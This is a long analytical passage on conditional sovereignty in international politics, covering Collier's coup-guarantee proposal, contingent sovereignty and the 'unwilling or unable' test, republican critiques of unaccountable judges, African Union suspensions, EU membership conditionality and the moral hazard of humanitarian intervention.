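Suppose, with invented numbers, that a term in office is worth 100 to the ruler. The ruler has a 60 per cent chance of winning a clean election and a 95 per cent chance of winning a rigged one. The risk of a successful coup is 30 per cent without the guarantee, 5 per cent with it, and 50 per cent if outsiders openly encourage a coup.

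| Ruler's choice | Chance of winning | Chance of avoiding a coup | Value to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign, and rig the election | 95% | 70% | 66.5 |
| Sign, and hold a clean election | 60% | 95% | 57 |
| Sign, rig the election and lose the guarantee | 95% | 70% | 66.5 |
| The same, but outsiders encourage a coup | 95% | 50% | 47.5 |

Losing the guarantee does not deter this ruler if the risk of a coup only returns to 30 per cent. Rigging becomes the worse choice only when the risk exceeds 40 per cent, the point at which its expected value (0.95 × 0.60 × 100 = 57) equals that of not rigging. The proposal may therefore depend on encouraging coups, which is its most objectionable part.

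This ruler would also do better by never signing. Only a ruler with more than a 70 per cent chance of winning honestly would do better by signing and holding a clean election than by staying out. The offer would mainly attract governments that were already popular, although it could still restrain those that signed and later lost support. Donors could attract others by paying them to sign.

The bargain also needs a credible judge. If the guarantor overlooks a rigged election, the ruler keeps both the stolen victory and the protection, which together are worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 100, or about 90. In this example, rigging becomes the ruler's better choice again once the guarantor overlooks more than about 22 per cent of rigged elections. A guarantor might overlook them because the ruler is a useful ally, or by honest mistake. Foreign observers largely praised Kenya's presidential election in August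 2017, but Kenya's Supreme Court annulled it three weeks later.

The army must also believe the guarantor's threat to reverse a coup. If officers would gain as much from a coup that lasts as they would lose from one that foreign troops reverse, they will attempt it whenever they think the chance of reversal is below half. West African governments have carried out some such threats but not others. In 2017 their troops entered Gambia after its president refused to accept defeat in an election, and he left. In 2023 they threatened force after Niger's army overthrew an elected president, but they never sent troops.

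In December 2025 Nigeria sent aircraft and troops to help Benin's government defeat a coup attempt. Benin's main opposition party had already been kept out of the coming presidential election. The government did not meet Collier's condition of fair elections but still received the protection he proposed, probably because its neighbours feared another military regime more than an unfair vote.

The army has no incentive to install a better government. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 after years of disputed elections and replaced him with his longtime ally Emmerson Mnangagwa. Observers from southern African states found that Zimbabwe's 2023 election fell short of regional standards. In Gabon, officers seized power in August 2023, minutes after officials declared President Ali Bongo the winner of an election that the opposition called fraudulent. Their leader, General Brice Oligui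 Nguema, won the presidency in 2025 with more than 90 per cent of the vote. Neither army was acting under Collier's scheme, and a guarantor could refuse to protect a junta until it held clean elections. But the guarantor would then be dealing with new rulers who controlled the army and had even less to fear from a coup.

Published replies to Collier were often hostile. William Easterly, another development economist, accused him in a 2009 exchange in the Boston Review of proposing to recolonise the poorest countries on the basis of poor statistics. Logan and Preble group his plan with proposals "to simply seize politico-military control" of failed states, which is unfair because governments could decline to join his scheme. Their stronger, wider objection is that outsiders have rarely built a working state and know too little about the places they want to fix. Both problems would affect a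 guarantor that had to predict what an army would do with power.

No country or organisation has adopted Collier's bargain. The African Union's rules come close to the opposite, because they provide for suspending a member after a coup even if the ousted ruler had cheated in elections. Under the bargain, a guarantor would have to risk its soldiers for foreign governments and would share the blame for coups it had encouraged.

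### Contingent sovereignty in American policy

Herbst, Englebert and Collier mostly wanted to improve how people were governed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted to stop other countries' failures from endangering the United States. Richard Haass, then head of policy planning at the State Department, explained their position in a speech in January 2003. Haass (2003), in *Sovereignty*, argued that a state's status is "contingent" on its meeting basic obligations to its citizens and to other countries, and that in extreme cases it could lose its immunity from armed intervention. He named three such cases:

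- a state commits genocide or crimes against humanity, or fails to prevent them;
- it supports or harbours international terrorists, or is "incapable of controlling terrorists operating from their territory";
- it has a history of aggression and support for terrorism, and seeks weapons of mass destruction.

R2P later covered little beyond the first of these and left the use of force to the Security Council. Haass said the United States would act "ideally with partners, but alone if necessary". He also wanted a high bar for intervention and a general presumption in favour of sovereignty. He spent much of the speech on helping weak states before they failed, and said the eight costliest state collapses of the 1990s had cost other countries more than $250 billion.

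The second case treats a government that cannot catch terrorists the same way as one that shelters them. Elden points out in *Contingent Sovereignty, Territorial Integrity and the Sanctity of Borders* (2006) that a state without effective control of its territory then has the rest of its sovereignty questioned too. The same idea appeared in the US National Defense Strategy of March 2005, which called for vigilance towards states that "lack the capacity to govern activity within their borders".

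Elden writes that the Bush administration used arguments for contingent sovereignty to justify its interventions in Afghanistan and Iraq. Its formal legal case, however, rested on self-defence in Afghanistan and on earlier Security Council resolutions in Iraq. Contingent sovereignty therefore influenced policy without becoming a legal rule. Iraq also showed the danger of letting an intervening state judge the facts, since the weapons of mass destruction the United States had cited did not exist.

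### The "unwilling or unable" test

The part about terrorism survived in a narrower legal form, the "unwilling or unable" test. Its supporters hold that a threatened state may use force against an armed group in another country without that country's permission, if the country is unable or unwilling to deal with the threat itself (Blum and Goldberg, *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, 2022). The group must usually have carried out an armed attack, and the response must still be necessary and proportionate.

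In *Unwilling or Unable*, the American lawyer Ashley Deeks (2012) tried to define the test more precisely. The threatened state would first have to seek the other government's consent or cooperation, then ask it to act and give it enough time. It would also have to assess how well that government controlled the area and whether its plans to suppress the threat were likely to work. In a hypothetical case in Deeks (2013), Israel could attack Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, in Turkey only if Turkey agreed or if Israel determined that Turkey was unwilling or unable to suppress the threat. These steps would make hasty attacks harder to justify, but the threatened state would still decide whether the other government had done enough.

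The test depends on policing, not on whether a government rules justly. A dictatorship whose secret police arrested every militant would pass, however many peaceful opponents they also arrested, while a democracy whose small army could not reach a remote border region would fail despite its best efforts. A government could improve its chances of passing by becoming more repressive.

Ohlin (2022) explains why the two halves of the test need different justifications. A state that could stop an armed group but refuses to is at fault, and its fault helps justify infringing its sovereignty. A state that is unable to stop the group is not to blame, and in that case Ohlin suggests that both states may have equal rights against each other, with the law favoring neither. The weaker state could then lawfully resist, though a country too weak to police its own territory will seldom be able to resist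 a foreign air force.

The legal status of the test is disputed. *Self-defence against non-state actors* cites some scholars who deny that an attack by a non-state group counts as an "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence. In Congo's case against Uganda, the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's plea of self-defence because it could not attribute the rebels' attacks to Congo's government. The court did not decide whether a state may respond to large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

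Deeks reports in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* that a growing number of states accept the test. The United States invoked it in a letter to the UN in September 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and Turkey also defended operations in Syria on this or similar grounds. Syria, Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela objected, and Mexico and Brazil have since criticised the test. Most governments have not taken a clear position, so it is hard to call the test settled law.

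Governments kept using this kind of reasoning in 2025 and 2026, often without naming the test. Two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India bombed sites in Pakistan, saying Pakistan had taken no visible step against terrorist groups on its territory. Pakistan denied involvement and invoked its own right of self-defence. But Pakistan made a similar complaint about Afghanistan when it bombed targets there in February 2026, after months of demanding that the Taliban restrain Pakistani militants.

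Lebanon is a clearer example of a government that was willing but unable. In August 2025 its cabinet told the army to plan the disarmament of Hezbollah, which was better armed than many national armies. Although the government had adopted the policy Israel wanted, Israel kept bombing Hezbollah targets in Lebanon, arguing that the group was rebuilding and that the Lebanese authorities were not stopping it.

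Qatar fared better after Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha on 9 September 2025. The next day Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told countries that harboured terrorists to expel them or bring them to justice, "because if you don't, we will". Qatar, which had hosted the Hamas office openly and with American approval in order to mediate, protested to the Security Council. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, condemned the strike, though without naming Israel. Within a month Netanyahu had apologised to Qatar, and President Donald Trump had promised to defend it. The American base in Qatar, the largest in the Middle East, probably did more to protect the country than any legal argument could have.

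The "unwilling or unable" test probably spread because a strong state can apply it alone, while most of the harm falls on the country it attacks. Derecognition would have required many governments to give up embassies and trade, and Collier's guarantee would have required one government to risk its troops. Article 51 obliges a state acting in self-defence to report to the Security Council immediately, but the Council seldom rules on whether the other government was unwilling or unable to stop the threat.

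## Who judges, and whether the judged can object

A state that relies on the "unwilling or unable" test decides for itself whether the country it wants to bomb has failed. Other forms of conditional sovereignty involve more judges, but most of these are also stronger than the state they judge and have something to gain from the verdict. Critics of these doctrines often accept the standards, since few people defend genocide or stolen elections. Their main objection concerns the judge:

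1. The standard may be sound, and the weak government may really have failed to meet it.
2. But the judge is stronger than that government and has interests of its own.
3. Nobody can overrule the judge or make it pay for a bad decision.
4. So a weak state is safe only as long as the judge wants it to be, however well it governs.
5. Living at another's mercy in this way is wrong in itself, even if the judge never misuses its power.

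### Domination without interference

The idea that dependence is itself a wrong comes from republican political theory, whose best-known modern proponent is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave can do mostly what he likes, but only because the master allows it.

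The same can be true of states. A guardian state might have the power to dismiss a small neighbour's government at any time, but never use it because its leaders are kind and happen to approve of the neighbour's policies. The neighbour is free if freedom just means that nobody interferes, but not on Pettit's view, because a new leader in the guardian state could end the neighbour's self-government.

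One party can also interfere with another without dominating it. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so when they refused to untie him they were following his orders. By the same reasoning, outsiders who act on terms that a state has set and can change do not dominate it.

Conditional sovereignty can increase strong states' domination of weak ones, even though strong states could invade weak ones long before anyone proposed it. A government that invades without a lawful excuse risks sanctions and the loss of allies, so it cannot act entirely at will. A doctrine that lets it declare its target unfit reduces those risks, especially if it has enough allies to support the declaration.

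Pettit later extended his theory to relations between states, in what he calls a republican law of peoples. He argues that peoples with representative governments should be free from domination by one another, by international agencies and by multinational companies, and should help other peoples get such governments. In his view, a dictatorship has a weaker claim to be left alone because it dominates the people it says it represents. Other republicans reply that outsiders who dominate a dictatorship also dominate its people, since they can decide whether and how the people replace their rulers.

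### Answering to nobody in particular

Cunliffe (2010), in *Dangerous duties*, argues that R2P makes power harder to hold to account. He was replying to Louise Arbour, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. She had welcomed R2P because it replaced a right to intervene, which states use when it suits them, with a duty that binds them all. She reasoned, partly from an International Court of Justice ruling that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide in Bosnia, that neighbouring states and powerful states with global reach have heavier duties of prevention than others.

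Cunliffe answers that a duty must belong to somebody in particular. No version of R2P specifies which state must act in a given crisis, and "because it is everyone's duty it is also no one's duty". Strong states therefore still choose when to act. Giving them heavier duties because they are strong would also give them a wider licence to police the weak.

In Cunliffe's view, R2P also shifts the burden of justification. Before R2P, a state claiming a right to intervene had to defend an exception to the rule, and others could suspect its motives. Under R2P, it can claim to act for humanity, while the target has to explain why it deserves to be left alone. He compares this to abolishing the presumption of innocence.

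His prediction that R2P would make force politically easier to use has not held up well since Libya. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran, American officials mainly claimed self-defence. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect pointed this out when it denied that R2P had prepared the way for the attack. The Centre has an obvious interest in denying it, but governments seem to prefer a justification that needs no Security Council vote.

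Cunliffe's other main point is that a government that owes its duties to an "international community" becomes responsible *for* its people rather than *to* them, and can blame unpopular decisions on outside obligations. Leaders of intervening states can also cite a duty to humanity to dismiss opposition at home. When several agencies run a territory together, as they did in Kosovo, its inhabitants cannot hold any single body responsible for the result.

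*The limits of sovereignty as responsibility* explains how protection can displace self-government. If a state's authority rests only on how well it protects people, Getachew argues, then in principle that authority could be transferred to an outside body that protects them better. Deng and his colleagues described governing as the management of conflict, which makes it a matter for experts. The 2005 text refers to "populations" rather than citizens, which to Getachew suggests people who passively receive protection rather than make demands on their state. She cites Nkrumah's view that without self-government, rights are only privileges that even a benevolent ruler can withdraw.

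In *The New Humanitarian Order*, the Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani reaches a similar conclusion from colonial history. He thinks humanitarian intervention "turns citizens into wards", whose only remaining right is to survive. Most countries keep full sovereignty, but outsiders suspend it in those they call "failed" or "rogue", mainly in Africa and the Middle East.

Mamdani's best example of an unaccountable guardian is Belgium, which governed Rwanda under a League of Nations mandate. Belgian officials turned Hutu and Tutsi into fixed racial categories and based legal discrimination on them. The League's leading members could not hold Belgium to account because they ran their own colonies in much the same way.

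The criticism of the word "populations" is less convincing. Mares notes that governments sometimes strip people of citizenship to disown them, so a duty owed only to citizens would leave out some of those in most danger. Deng wrote of protecting "all nationals" for this reason. R2P's wording can include such people without making them passive. Whether they have any say depends on who runs the protection and whether the people being protected can remove whoever runs it.

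### Selective enforcement

In *Humanitarian Intervention and State Sovereignty* (2002), the Indian-born political scientist Mohammed Ayoob doubted that a judge whom nobody can overrule would be fair. As long as a few powerful states choose which emergencies deserve a response, he argued, weaker states will suspect that strategic interests explain the choice, and intervention will remind them of the old standard of civilisation. Ayoob also observed that European states were built over centuries of violence, with no outside judges, while new states must establish order within decades and under scrutiny. This helps explain why weak states so often fail tests of how they govern, though it does not excuse atrocities. He proposed that a separate council, with members from every region and no veto, authorise intervention.

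Mamdani compares the United States' campaign against insurgents in Iraq, which began after it invaded in 2003, with the Sudanese government's campaign against rebels in Darfur at the same time. Both campaigns brutalised civilians, but American officials described only Sudan's as genocide. The legal definition requires an intention to destroy a group, so the label could in principle fit one campaign and not the other. Mamdani's question, "who decides?", still matters, because governments are far more willing to demand intervention once they have called a crisis genocide.

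He also criticised the International Criminal Court. By 2008 it had opened investigations only in Sudan, Uganda, the Central African Republic and Congo, where the United States had no major objection. The United States had not joined the court, and by June 2003 it had persuaded thirty-seven countries to promise not to hand over Americans to it. India objected that the Security Council could refer cases to the court, or block them, even though some Council members had not accepted the court's authority.

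The court has since issued warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, so it no longer pursues only Africans. But neither man has stood trial. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges, so even judges who are independent of powerful states can be vulnerable to them.

Statistical studies support a more favorable view of the UN than these critics hold. Beardsley and Schmidt (2012), in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, examined more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002. The severity of a crisis predicted UN involvement better than the interests of the Security Council's five permanent members did. Gilligan and Stedman (2003), in *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?*, found that the UN was more likely to send peacekeepers to civil wars with more deaths, but less likely to send them where the government had a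 large army.

Binder (2015), in *Paths to Intervention*, compared the Council's responses to 31 humanitarian crises after the Cold War. The Council took strong action only when suffering was great, international institutions were already heavily involved, and the crisis was either harming neighbouring countries or taking place in a state too weak to resist.

The Council does respond to need, so the claim that it acts only for its members' benefit is too strong. But a government's ability to fight back also affects what happens to it. This is reasonable, because a war against a large army may kill more people than it saves, but it leaves weak governments with much more to fear from the standard than strong ones.

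Averages can also hide the cases in which a permanent member is most involved. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but only in votes on peaceful settlement. Between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six draft resolutions on the war in Gaza.

A guilty government can't clear itself by pointing out that others went unpunished. A speeding driver deserves the fine even if the police missed ten other speeders. But if the police never stop the mayor's friends, other drivers can reasonably complain about the police and fear being stopped for reasons that have little to do with speed.

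### Rulers can dominate too

The argument from domination also applies inside a state. A dictator can interfere in his subjects' lives at will, and is seldom as kind as the imaginary guardian. If outsiders must never intervene, his subjects live under a judge whom nobody can overrule. Unconditional sovereignty protects them from foreign domination but may leave them under worse domination by their own ruler.

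Cunliffe answers that sovereignty belongs to the people, who must impose their will on the state themselves, as the Americans and French did in the eighteenth century. He concedes that some intervention may be necessary, but he would keep the rule against it so that interveners had to admit they were breaking it and accept the political consequences. The main advantage of this approach is that it keeps the burden of justification on the stronger party. But it does not guarantee that victims will get help, and strong states would still decide when to break the rule.

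Popular sovereignty also assumes agreement on who the people are. Mares points out that governments after independence often treated a minority as a leftover of colonial rule. Myanmar did this to the Rohingya, and Idi Amin to South Asians in Uganda. Giving the majority more power would not necessarily have protected these groups. Getachew acknowledges the problem, writing that it is hard today to share Nkrumah's faith in the democratic state.

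Strict non-intervention would not free weak states from outside domination either. Nkrumah warned that a country could be legally independent and still at the mercy of lenders, foreign companies and larger trading partners. Getachew discusses a proposal by the philosopher Cristina Lafont to use R2P against such pressures. For example, a poor state could invoke its duty to protect its people's health when challenging international patent rules that put medicines out of reach. This would make the doctrine work in weak states' favor, but it requires reading R2P much more broadly than the 2005 text, which covers four crimes.

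### Holding interveners to account

Buchanan and the American political scientist Robert Keohane accept that somebody must sometimes judge a failing government, and they try to make the judge accountable. They think this requires standards, information about whether the powerful have met them, and a way to penalise those who have not.

In 2004 they applied this to preventive force, meaning attacks to stop a serious but not yet imminent threat of mass violence. A government that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to a later review. After the fighting, an impartial commission would enter the territory and compare the government's claims with what it found. If the claims had been wrong, the interveners would pay for the damage, and if they had been right, states that had opposed the action would share the cost. A coalition of democracies could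 authorise force if the Council failed to act, but would be subject to the same review.

Under this plan, the United States would have had to compensate Iraq after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction. That prospect might have made the United States more careful with its evidence, but it would probably have refused to sign such an agreement. The plan is more likely to constrain a government that needs partners, because they can refuse to help unless it accepts the review.

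Buchanan and Keohane later suggested that a fragile democracy could authorise a group of states in advance to intervene if a coup or mass violence occurred. The weaker party would set the terms, much as Ulysses did with his sailors, so this plan is less exposed to the charge of domination than Collier's, in which outsiders would set them. But a later government might not want the arrangement, and the guarantors would still have to decide whether such an emergency had occurred. To keep control, the protected state would need a say in that decision and a way to cancel the arrangement.

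### Judgement by peers

Nkrumah wanted African states to remedy domination by sharing sovereignty. Ghana's 1960 constitution allowed its parliament to surrender some or all of the country's sovereignty to a future union of African states. The African Union is much looser than the federation he wanted, but its members do judge one another. They agreed to do so in its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, before ICISS reported. This supports Mares's argument that Africans helped to make R2P rather than simply receiving it.

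Article 4(h) of the Act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and no member has a veto. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union would still need the Security Council's permission, which the UN Charter requires for enforcement action by regional bodies.

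The Union has never used Article 4(h). In Darfur it sent peacekeepers with Sudan's consent. It came closest in Burundi, where President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term in 2015 led to protests, a failed coup and killings. On 17 December 2015 the Union's fifteen-member Peace and Security Council authorised a force of up to 5,000 to protect civilians. It gave Burundi 96 hours to accept the force, and said it would otherwise recommend intervention under Article 4(h).

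Burundi refused and said it would treat the troops as invaders. By the time the heads of state met at the end of January 2016, hundreds of people had died and more than 200,000 had fled. The leaders did not authorise the force and instead sent five of their own to talk to Nkurunziza. Burundi also won another term on the Peace and Security Council.

The leaders had practical reasons for caution, since no country was eager to fight Burundi's army and Burundi supplied thousands of soldiers to the Union's mission in Somalia. But some of them had also outstayed their own term limits and had reason to fear the precedent. Judges who may one day be judged themselves are less likely to abuse their power over a weak state, but they may also be too lenient towards its ruler.

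The Union has been much more willing to act against coups. Article 4(p) condemns unconstitutional changes of government, and Article 30 bars governments that come to power this way from the Union's activities. In practice, the Peace and Security Council suspends the country. A council member whose own situation is under discussion may present its case, but must then withdraw and cannot vote. Russia faced no such rule when the UN Security Council discussed Ukraine.

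A suspended state remains a member and keeps its recognition, its borders and its immunity from force. The suspension ends once the state restores constitutional government. The Union suspended Sudan in June 2019, for example, and lifted the suspension that September after soldiers and civilians formed a joint government. It suspended Sudan again after the army seized full power in 2021.

The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which took effect in 2012, bars people who carry out a coup from standing in the election that restores civilian rule. The African Union has often not enforced this ban. It readmitted Egypt in 2014 after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who had led a coup the year before, won the presidency. El-Sisi chaired the Union in 2019. The Union readmitted Gabon in 2025 after another coup leader, General Oligui Nguema, won election.

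Some military takeovers brought no suspension. When Chad's president, Idriss Déby, died in April 2021, officers set aside the constitution and installed his son Mahamat. The Union did not suspend Chad. Chad's army was important in the fight against jihadists, and its former foreign minister chaired the Union's executive commission. The Union also did not suspend Zimbabwe after the army removed Mugabe in 2017.

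The larger inconsistency is that the Union treats presidents more leniently than soldiers. The African Charter also forbids incumbents to change the constitution in ways that prevent a democratic change of government, but the Union has not suspended a country for this. Alpha Condé of Guinea changed the constitution and won a third term in 2020, and Guinea stayed in good standing. When the army overthrew him the next year, the Union suspended Guinea within days.

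The rule's effect on coups is uncertain. In 2014, Issaka Souaré credited it with helping to make them rarer. But since August 2020 soldiers have seized power twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and once each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. At the start of 2026, suspended members included Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan. Suspension may deter some officers, but it is too mild to stop those who expect to become president.

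### Safeguards for the weaker party

A fairer system would need safeguards that address the objection to the judge. If the same test applies to strong and weak states, the judge is also bound by it and has a reason to interpret it carefully. An independent judge has less to gain from the verdict. Advance notice, a hearing and written reasons let the weaker party show that the judge is mistaken. Proportionate consequences limit the harm a mistaken or biased judge can do. If the conditions for regaining standing are published, a state can meet them by its own efforts, without having to win the judge's favour.

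| Arrangement | Same test for all | Independent judge | Notice and hearing | Proportionate consequences | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2P, 2005 text | On paper, but permanent members can veto action | No | Peaceful means come first; no duty to give reasons | Measures can escalate; no criteria for the use of force | None set |
| European Community recognition, 1991 | No, only new states | A legal commission, but only advisory | Published conditions, with a week to apply | The applicant stays unrecognised | Meet the missing condition, though Macedonia did and still had to wait |
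| Shared sovereignty | No, only states that need outside help | No, the partners judge | Through negotiation | Limited to the agreed fields | The agreement ends |
| Neotrusteeship in Bosnia and Gaza | No | No | Little or no right of appeal | Outsiders can override or replace local government | Outsiders must be satisfied |
| "Unwilling or unable" test | In theory, but weak states can rarely use it | No, the attacker judges | Only in stricter versions | Force must be proportionate | None set |
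| African Union suspension | For all members, but applied unevenly | Elected peers, without a veto | A hearing, after which the state withdraws | Loss of participation only | Restore constitutional government |

The African Union's suspensions have more of these features than any other arrangement in the table, probably because they also put the least at risk, and governments agree more easily to fair procedures when they have little to lose. The arrangements that threaten a country with bombing or outside rule have the weakest safeguards, although a mistake there does the most harm.

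Some of the safeguards also take time. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered roughly 800,000 people in a hundred days, or about 8,000 a day. At that rate, more than 100,000 people would have been killed during two weeks of notice and hearings. Domestic law deals with a similar problem by letting the police arrest a suspect at once but requiring them to bring him before a judge soon afterwards. An international version could authorise a short emergency mission that ended automatically unless an independent panel, after hearing the target government, found that the danger continued. Buchanan and Keohane's review comes only after the fighting, too late to stop a mistake, though it can still lead to compensation. In Libya, an early expiry date would have forced NATO's members to return to the Security Council and defend regime change before completing it.

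## How weak governments respond to conditions

Governments and their opponents adapt to being judged, however fair the judge. Some governments do what the standard requires. Others copy the outward signs of good government, or look for weapons or a powerful ally so that nobody can enforce a verdict against them. The prospect of foreign help also gives rebels more reason to take up arms.

### Compliance: joining the European Union

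The best evidence that conditions can improve how a country is governed comes from candidates for EU membership. Before joining in 2004 or 2007, ten formerly communist countries had to meet political conditions, such as democracy and the rule of law, and adopt the EU's large body of existing law. *Governance by conditionality*, which drew on comparative case studies across many countries and policy areas, found that whether candidates adopted EU rules depended on how credible the EU's conditions were and how burdensome the rules were at home.

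Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, reviewed later studies to see whether this explanation still held. In their model, a government weighs the reward against what it would give up by complying. A large reward that will arrive soon has more influence than a distant one, and clear conditions work better than vague ones. The government must also believe that the EU will admit it if it complies and refuse if it does not. The EU needed the candidates much less than they needed it, which made its threat to refuse convincing but gave them reason to doubt its promise to admit them. As negotiations advanced and the EU invested in them, the promise became more believable and the threat less so.

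Turkey's reforms faltered as the promise of EU membership weakened. It became an official candidate in 1999 and carried out substantial reforms, helped by a new governing party that wanted to limit the power of the old secular establishment. Membership talks began in 2005, but surveys over the next five years found that 55 to 59 per cent of EU citizens opposed Turkish membership even if Turkey met the conditions. France and Austria said they would hold referendums on it. Turkey's reforms became selective, and after 2010 it moved away from EU standards.

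The European Commission repeatedly recommended starting membership talks with Macedonia, but Greece blocked them over the country's name. Macedonia's adoption of EU rules slowed after 2010, picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013 when a way round the dispute seemed possible, and then slowed again. The revival is good evidence that the credibility of the membership offer mattered, because little else about the country had changed.

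Credible rewards could also persuade governments to take steps that risked serious political damage, as when Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal in 2005. In December 2010, as its membership talks neared their end, Croatia had a former prime minister from the governing party arrested in a corruption case. Serbia began a serious dialogue with Kosovo in 2011 after the EU made clear that Serbia could not advance toward membership otherwise, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status.

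The record probably makes the method look somewhat more effective than it is. The countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 started closer to EU standards than the Balkan candidates did, and membership was popular with their voters. Some of these countries would have reformed anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

Once countries had joined, the EU could no longer withhold membership, so the model predicted that their compliance would decline. But their compliance with market rules did not decline. Between 2008 and 2015 the Commission sent most new members fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than it sent most old members, with Poland the main exception. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier find this puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that some new members had set up specialised offices to apply EU law before they joined, and that the EU's court can still fine governments that break it.

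EU conditions did less to protect democracy in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015, where governments concentrated power and weakened their opponents. The EU can suspend a member's rights for this, but only if all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach exists, and each of these two governments could block such a finding against the other. The EU had more success when Hungary forced judges into early retirement, because this also broke an ordinary EU law. Hungary eventually complied, but it compensated the judges rather than reinstating them.

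The EU has since tried withholding money. It suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary in December 2022. A year later the Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen funds, saying that Hungary had reformed its courts as required. It did so the day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine, so the EU's judgement looked negotiable. In Poland, it was voters who removed the government in October 2023.

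The EU promised the Western Balkans membership in 2003, but by 2026 only Croatia had joined. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the promise more believable for some of the other countries. Montenegro had provisionally closed 12 of its 33 negotiating chapters by the end of 2025 and hoped to join in 2028, while Albania had opened all of its chapters in little more than a year. Serbia had opened none since December 2021. North Macedonia had changed its name to satisfy Greece, but France and then Bulgaria blocked its membership bid. Bulgaria wanted North Macedonia's constitution to mention Bulgarians, which has little to do with how well the country is governed.

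### Imitation: good laws and unchanged practice

A government that cannot or will not meet a standard may still appear to meet it. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this "isomorphic mimicry", copying institutions that work elsewhere without what makes them work. Donors encourage it by rewarding governments for adopting approved laws and organisations, which are much easier to check than what officials do every day. The new organisations then receive tasks far beyond their ability, and their failure discredits the reform.

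Mozambique's budget system is the most useful example. After its civil war, the country rewrote its financial laws and installed an advanced computer system to manage public money. It scored higher than every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius on an assessment framework designed by donors. But its scores averaged a B on measures of laws and formal procedures and only a C on measures of what officials did in practice. The budget documents were exemplary, but spending was hard to trace, and powerful state-owned companies reported little or nothing. Officials complained that the system required management skills they lacked and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

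Later events suggest that the weakness was serious. In 2013 and 2014 three state-owned companies borrowed about $2 billion with government guarantees that parliament had not approved. More than half of this debt stayed hidden until 2016, when the International Monetary Fund and other donors suspended their support.

The gap between a B and a C does not prove that Mozambique's government set out to deceive donors. Passing a law is easier than applying it, so an honest reformer would also score better on form at first. The gap is more suspicious if it lasts for many years, or if the unreformed parts are the ones where powerful people make their money, as was the case with the hidden loans.

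Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long weak states would take to reach Singapore's level of state capability. They divided each country's current score by its years of independence and assumed it would keep improving at that pace. Myanmar had gained 1.5 points in sixty years and was 7.5 points behind, so it would need another 300 years. The fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average. These figures show how unrealistic many reform timetables are, but they are poor forecasts, because few countries develop at a steady pace. They also don't show that imitation caused the slow progress, since war or poverty could have caused it.

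Donors have their own reasons to accept reforms that are only for show. Menkhaus, a specialist on Somalia, writes that in the 1990s the UN and its agencies could repeatedly fail to build governments and face "virtually no repercussions". The governments that paid for the missions often wanted mainly to be seen doing something. If neither the donor nor the recipient government loses much when a reform fails, a new courthouse or an anti-corruption law may satisfy both.

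### Moral hazard: rebels who count on rescue

Moral hazard is an idea from insurance. A driver whose car is insured against theft may park it in a riskier place, and a dishonest one may arrange to have it stolen. Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that the prospect of foreign rescue has similar effects on groups vulnerable to mass violence. Their leaders may start a rebellion they could not win alone, or deliberately provoke the government into killing civilians so that outsiders will intervene. Help often comes too late to protect the civilians.

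Kuperman noted that most persecuted groups do not rebel. In 1995, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were fighting a sizeable rebellion. Rebellion also often comes before mass killing. A study of 44 episodes of genocide and political mass murder between 1943 and 1988 found that in at least 30, the victims' group had challenged the state's authority. Kuperman therefore asked why any group would take such a risk.

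Suppose, with invented numbers, that independence is worth 100 to a group's leaders. They have a 5 per cent chance of winning alone and a 60 per cent chance with foreign help, and they count the expected retaliation against their people as a loss of 30. Without hope of help, rebelling is worth 5 − 30, or −25, so they stay quiet. They rebel once they think the chance of intervention is above about 45 per cent. If they care less about civilian deaths and count the retaliation as a loss of only 10, a chance above about 9 per cent is enough. But the prospect of intervention may also frighten the government into restraint, and then fewer people might die even if more groups rebelled.

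Kuperman tested his argument on Bosnia and Kosovo by interviewing at least a dozen leaders from each and comparing their accounts with press reports and the recollections of political opponents. He looked for evidence that the leaders had expected no retaliation, thought their people would suffer anyway, or believed they could win alone. He concluded that none of these beliefs explained what the leaders did.

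In February and March 1992, Bosnia's Muslim leaders twice accepted and then abandoned a European plan to divide the republic into ethnic cantons before independence. Serb leaders had warned them repeatedly that secession would mean war. The Muslims had a militia of more than 100,000 men but only about 50,000 weapons, and they knew it could not defeat the Yugoslav army. President Alija Izetbegović told Kuperman that he had expected other countries to recognise Bosnia and then defend it. Omer Behmen, an influential figure in Izetbegović's party, said the Muslims needed to hold out until other countries stepped in. Most of the leaders expected several thousand deaths. About 100,000 people died, and the 1995 settlement divided Bosnia much as the abandoned plan would have.

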